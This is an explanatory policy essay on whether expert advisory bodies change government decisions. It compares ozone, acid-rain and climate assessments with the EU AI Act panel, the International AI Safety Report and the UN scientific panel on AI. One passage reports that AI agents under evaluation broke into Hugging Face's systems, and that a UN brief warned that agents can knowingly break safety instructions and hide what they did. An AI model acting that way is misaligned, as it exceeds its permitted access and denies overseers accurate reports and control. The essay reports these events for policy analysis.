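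When Republicans won control of both houses in 1994 and promised to shrink government, the office was an easy target for cuts. It cost about $22 million a year. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, fought to save it, but Congress ended its funding in 1995. The law that created it was never repealed, and attempts to restore its funding have failed. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of its work, with a larger science and technology team it formed in 2019.

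The legislators on the board of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment kept it relevant and fairly balanced for two decades, but they did not give enough of their colleagues a reason to defend it. Congress closed the office by leaving its funding out of a budget. The UK's Climate Change Committee has legal protection, because a government that wants to abolish it has to repeal or amend a law in public.

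### The EU panel that can raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Unlike most advisers, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert has to identify the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the concern.

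The panel can also use an alert to propose that a model belongs in the Act's stricter category for systemic risk. For example, if a model falls below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations but tests show it is very good at cyberattacks, the panel could alert the AI Office. The Commission could then designate the model, which would bring the same duties as crossing the threshold.

The Commission may act on an alert, but the Act does not require it to. It must tell the member states' AI board about any measures it takes, which is weaker than a duty to publish reasons for doing nothing. The public might never learn that the Commission had ignored a well-founded alert. Britain's Climate Change Committee, by contrast, can force a public reply but cannot start an investigation of a company.

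The alerts have only recently had much force. The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Four months is too short to judge whether alerts will lead to any of these actions. The panel will need evidence from inside companies and may have to ask the AI Office to get it.

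### What an adoption rate leaves out

An adviser can get a high adoption rate by recommending what the government was going to do anyway. Suppose one committee makes 100 recommendations and the government adopts 80, but had already planned 75 of those 80. The committee changed five decisions. If a second committee gets 20 of its 100 recommendations adopted, and the government had already planned two of those, that committee changed 18 decisions despite its lower adoption rate.

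Nobody has good figures for what these governments would have done without their advisers. A researcher could make a rough estimate by asking a few officials, before each report came out, which of its likely recommendations they already planned to adopt. The researcher could seal the answers and compare them some years later with what the government did. Officials might exaggerate their plans, but they would have to do so before seeing the advice.

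Another problem with comparing these bodies is that nobody assigned them to governments at random. Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously, and the enthusiasm that led it to give the committee a right to a reply would also have made ministers more willing to accept the committee's early advice. A government with no interest in climate change would probably not have created the committee, and if it had been forced to have one, the acceptance rate might have been much lower than 23 percent.

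Comparing a single body before and after a change is more informative, because its country is the same and its reputation changes little. The British committee made recommendations on adaptation for several years before 2015, when ministers first had to answer them. Researchers could check whether the government carried out a larger share of the later recommendations than of the earlier ones. They could allow for changes in the political mood by using the committee's advice on cutting emissions, which the government always had to answer. This would be the closest thing yet to a test of whether a duty to respond changes what governments do. Dudley and colleagues studied only whether the government accepted recommendations in writing, and they recommend that others study whether it carried out the ones it accepted.

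## Do international scientific assessments change what governments do?

An adviser inside one country knows which government should respond, but international assessments address nearly 200 governments, none of which is required to. Many people have nevertheless called for an "IPCC for AI", modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Eric Schmidt and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman did so in the *Financial Times* in October 2023. These proposals rest on the assumption that governments will act once they agree on the facts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seemed to share it in July 2026, when a UN panel on AI published its first report. He predicted that a conference the following week would begin to "turn science into shared action" (UN, 2026).

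Scientists have assessed the ozone layer, acid rain and climate change for governments for decades, so there is a record to check this against.

### Ozone reviews written into the treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires member countries to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment, and the panels have a year to report. The experts therefore know when governments will need their conclusions and for which decision.

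According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the Parties endorsed the first panels in 1989 and merged two of them a year later into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). For the first review, a working group of governments had to combine the panels' reports into one and draft recommendations. Under the terms of reference published by UNEP, the Parties were to receive the combined report at least eight months before they met.

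At that meeting, in London in June 1990, the Parties replaced a planned 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The treaty made this fairly easy. If the Parties cannot reach consensus on a tighter limit for a chemical already listed, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, and the new limit binds every Party without new ratification.

The panels were only part of the reason for the phase-out. In May 1989, at the same meeting that endorsed the panels, governments had already declared that they wanted to end CFCs by 2000. They had also signed the original treaty before scientists were sure what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits the technology assessments with much of what came later. The assessments drew in industry engineers who knew how fast users could switch to substitutes,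 which a government could not easily find out by itself.

*Assessment Panels*, an archived page about the treaty, explains that TEAP also reports every year on progress with alternatives. Part of its yearly work concerns exemptions. Many countries, for instance, wanted to keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers after the general ban. Such a request goes through three steps:

1. The government explains why the use is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and why no feasible alternative exists.
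2. TEAP checks the request and recommends approving all of it, some of it or none.
3. The Parties decide at their annual meeting.

Methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests, had its own exemptions and caused more trouble because American growers did not want to lose it. The Parties could not settle the first exemption requests at their 2003 meeting and had to hold an extra meeting in March 2004. They allowed the United States about 9,550 tonnes for 2005 but only 235 tonnes for 2016, the last year its growers had an exemption.

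These tonnages measure how far the exemptions shrank, but not how often the Parties followed the panel's advice. Even a high adoption rate would be hard to interpret, because governments write their requests to fit the panel's criteria.

### A model at the acid rain talks

Sulfur from power stations turns to acid in the air and often falls in another country. In 1985 a group of mostly European governments agreed to each cut their sulfur emissions by 30 percent. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model. An equal cut is easy to negotiate but wasteful, since a tonne of sulfur does far more damage in some places than in others.

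Negotiators of the second sulfur protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994, used RAINS, a computer model from IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna. The model combined each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, how wind carried sulfur across Europe, and how much acid soils and lakes could take. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines this last quantity, the "critical load", as the highest yearly deposition unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term.

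Getting every region down to its critical load would have been impossible or extremely expensive, so the negotiators worked from a plan to close 60 percent of the gap:

target = 1990 deposition − 0.6 × (1990 deposition − critical load)

A region that received 20 units of sulfur and could tolerate 10 would have a target of 14. The model then searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet the targets. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* calls this "optimization mode".

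The cheapest plan can require cuts from the country that pays more per tonne. Suppose a region has to receive 10,000 tonnes less sulfur, and half of country A's emissions land there but only a tenth of country B's. Country A would have to cut 20,000 tonnes, which would cost €10 million at €500 each. Country B would have to cut 100,000 tonnes, which would cost €30 million even at €300 each.

The protocol set a different target for each country, but negotiators did not simply copy the model's results. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 83 percent from 1980 levels by 2000. Britain agreed to an 80 percent cut but had until 2010 to reach it.

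IIASA's *The RAINS Model* says it is "no exaggeration" that a later agreement on several pollutants could not have been negotiated without a model like RAINS. IIASA built the model, so it has an interest in making this claim. But negotiators clearly did use RAINS in 1994, since *Use of Scientific Inputs for Environmental Policy-Making* (1995), an article in the European Commission's research repository, also describes its role in the Oslo talks.

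It is unclear how much the RAINS model contributed to Europe's cleaner air, because emissions were already falling as power stations switched from coal to gas and heavy industry collapsed in the former communist countries. *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* contrasts Europe with the United States, which spent about $500 million on a ten-year acid rain assessment but passed its law on sulfur in 1990, before the assessment was finished. Governments can therefore act on acid rain without waiting for the experts. RAINS probably had more effect on how European governments divided up the cuts than on whether they made any.

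### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments have a much larger part in the IPCC, which was founded in 1988. They agree on the outline of each report, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Delegates and authors then meet, usually for about a week, and the delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing it.

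Line-by-line government approval gives the IPCC's summaries legitimacy, because a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegate approved. The main drawback is that it takes time. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. Delegates can also keep findings out of the summary. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the figures stayed in the full report. The ozone panels do not need this approval for their summaries, and their advice has had at least as much effect.

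Approving an assessment's summary also commits a government to very little. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

In Britain, the same report helped change the law. A week after it came out, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee whether to revise the country's 2050 target. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament approved it in June. New climate science was one of the grounds on which the Climate Change Act let ministers revise the target, so they could act on the report under existing law. Large climate protests that spring also put pressure on ministers, but few national decisions can be traced so directly to the IPCC.

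The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on IPCC assessments, among others, for its 2009 endangerment finding. This helped the finding survive in court, but a later administration still rescinded it.

The IPCC's effect on climate policy in general is much harder to judge. Its reports appeared before the climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, and they gave negotiators common terms and numbers. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, but every country had its reports, so there is no country without them to use as a comparison. For the same reason, the reports alone cannot explain why some governments have done so much more than others.

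*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and others, compared assessments of several environmental problems and found that many had little influence. The influence of the others came less from the published document than from long contact between experts and the people who would use their findings. The IPCC puts scientists in contact with government delegates, but the delegates are often not the people who set energy prices or approve power stations at home.

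### The International AI Safety Report

AI now has two international assessments, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for the older one, the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated the material on capabilities and risks that October, and a second update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covered risk management in November. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

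The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February, with contributions from more than 100 experts. People nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations reviewed a draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Unlike at the IPCC, the writers had the final say over every line. The report contains no policy recommendations. It lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated reviewers.

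The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It deals with risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It calls the choice governments face between acting early and waiting for proof the "evidence dilemma".

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

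The newer assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its mandate excludes military AI.

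The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

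Governments have less control over this panel than over the IPCC. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The resulting resolution was vague and left the panel's working methods open. Tony Oweke, who wrote the analysis, had represented the developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN.

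The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Five days later, the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day UN conference. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

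The Dialogue had little power to act on the report, because its mandate is to discuss international cooperation and share good practice. Its formal output is a summary by its co-chairs, who come from two of the governments. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. One was that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", which probably didn't require any government to change a policy.

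Governments and the panel also had different priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the conference, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports this ranking and adds that the panel's co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

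The panel responded quickly when, in the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It published a brief on the incident on September 21. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarizes the brief, which concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

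The panel released an unedited version of the brief so that leaders would have it at the General Assembly that week. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. An IPCC-style report on the same incident would have had more review but might have come out after several new generations of AI models.

Critics have also questioned the panel's legitimacy. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and expects policies based on that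 definition to neglect their responsibility.

### Decisions traced to either assessment

The best candidate for an international assessment changing a law is the set of incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Tanner and colleagues, summarizing a July 2026 meeting of policy experts, write that these rules draw on both the state's own expert report and the International AI Safety Report. A California State Assembly committee analysis, apparently of the same bill, attributes amendments to the state's expert group. Both accounts could be right, because Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both reports and could have carried ideas from one to the other. But an earlier bill, SB 1047, already required incident reporting, and the legislature passed it before the first full international report existed.

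Participants at the same meeting also said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. If officials took the categories from the report, that is conceptual use in a country with much of the world's AI industry. But the categories are fairly obvious, so officials could have arrived at them without it. The participants also spoke anonymously, so readers cannot ask them how they know.

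The UN panel has had only a few months to influence anyone. Some participants credited its first report with widening the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. This change in what diplomats discuss is roughly what one would expect from information alone, given the trials on legislators.

### Which of ozone's advantages AI has

Each assessment has a different place in the decisions it is supposed to inform.

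| Assessment | Who has the final say on the text | How often | What governments do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | The experts | At least every four years; TEAP also yearly | Review binding limits and decide on exemptions |
| IPCC | Governments, for the summary | Every six to seven years | Use it in climate talks and national policy |
| International AI Safety Report | The writers | Yearly, with updates in 2025 | Discuss it at AI summits |
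| UN panel on AI | The panel | Yearly, with extra briefs | Discuss it at the Global Dialogue |

AI does resemble the ozone case in having few producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its decision in 1988 to stop making them mattered a great deal. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the industry. But the United States, which pressed for strong limits on CFCs, voted against the UN panel on AI and regards China as its main rival in the technology. AI is also harder to control once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because people can copy it without a factory.

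A bigger difference is that DuPont and its competitors could sell other chemicals for refrigerators, and TEAP could say for each use whether a replacement was ready. Companies that build powerful AI agents have no equally profitable product to switch to. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to develop AI without goals of its own, partly as a safer alternative to agents. If such AI worked nearly as well as agents, a technology panel could tell governments which uses no longer needed the riskier kind. For now, the available measures, such as testing and monitoring, mostly add costs to the same product.

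AI also changes much faster than the chemical industry did. The UN panel estimated in July 2026 that the length of software task an AI agent can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of between 116 and 4,096 over the four years that Article 6 allows between reviews. The trend is unlikely to continue smoothly for that long, but a regulator using a four-year-old assessment of AI would still be relying on a description of different technology. A yearly report with briefs in between is a sensible response, and TEAP's annual reports are a better precedent for it than the IPCC's long cycle.

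Faster reports won't help much if no decision depends on them. There are no global limits on AI, and no treaty obliges governments to revisit such limits when the UN panel reports. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members serve until February 2029. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies in its session starting in September 2027.

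Even under a treaty with fixed reviews, governments would need something to measure. Negotiators could check proposed pollution cuts against measurements of ozone in the atmosphere or sulfur in lakes. AI has no equivalent of pollution's "critical load", which would be a level of capability below which experts agree that serious harm is unlikely. Training compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger.

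California has something closer to Article 6, on a small scale. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review new evidence every year and recommend whether the legislature should update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department can draw on both international assessments, and because its recommendations go to the legislature, outsiders should be able to see whether it did.
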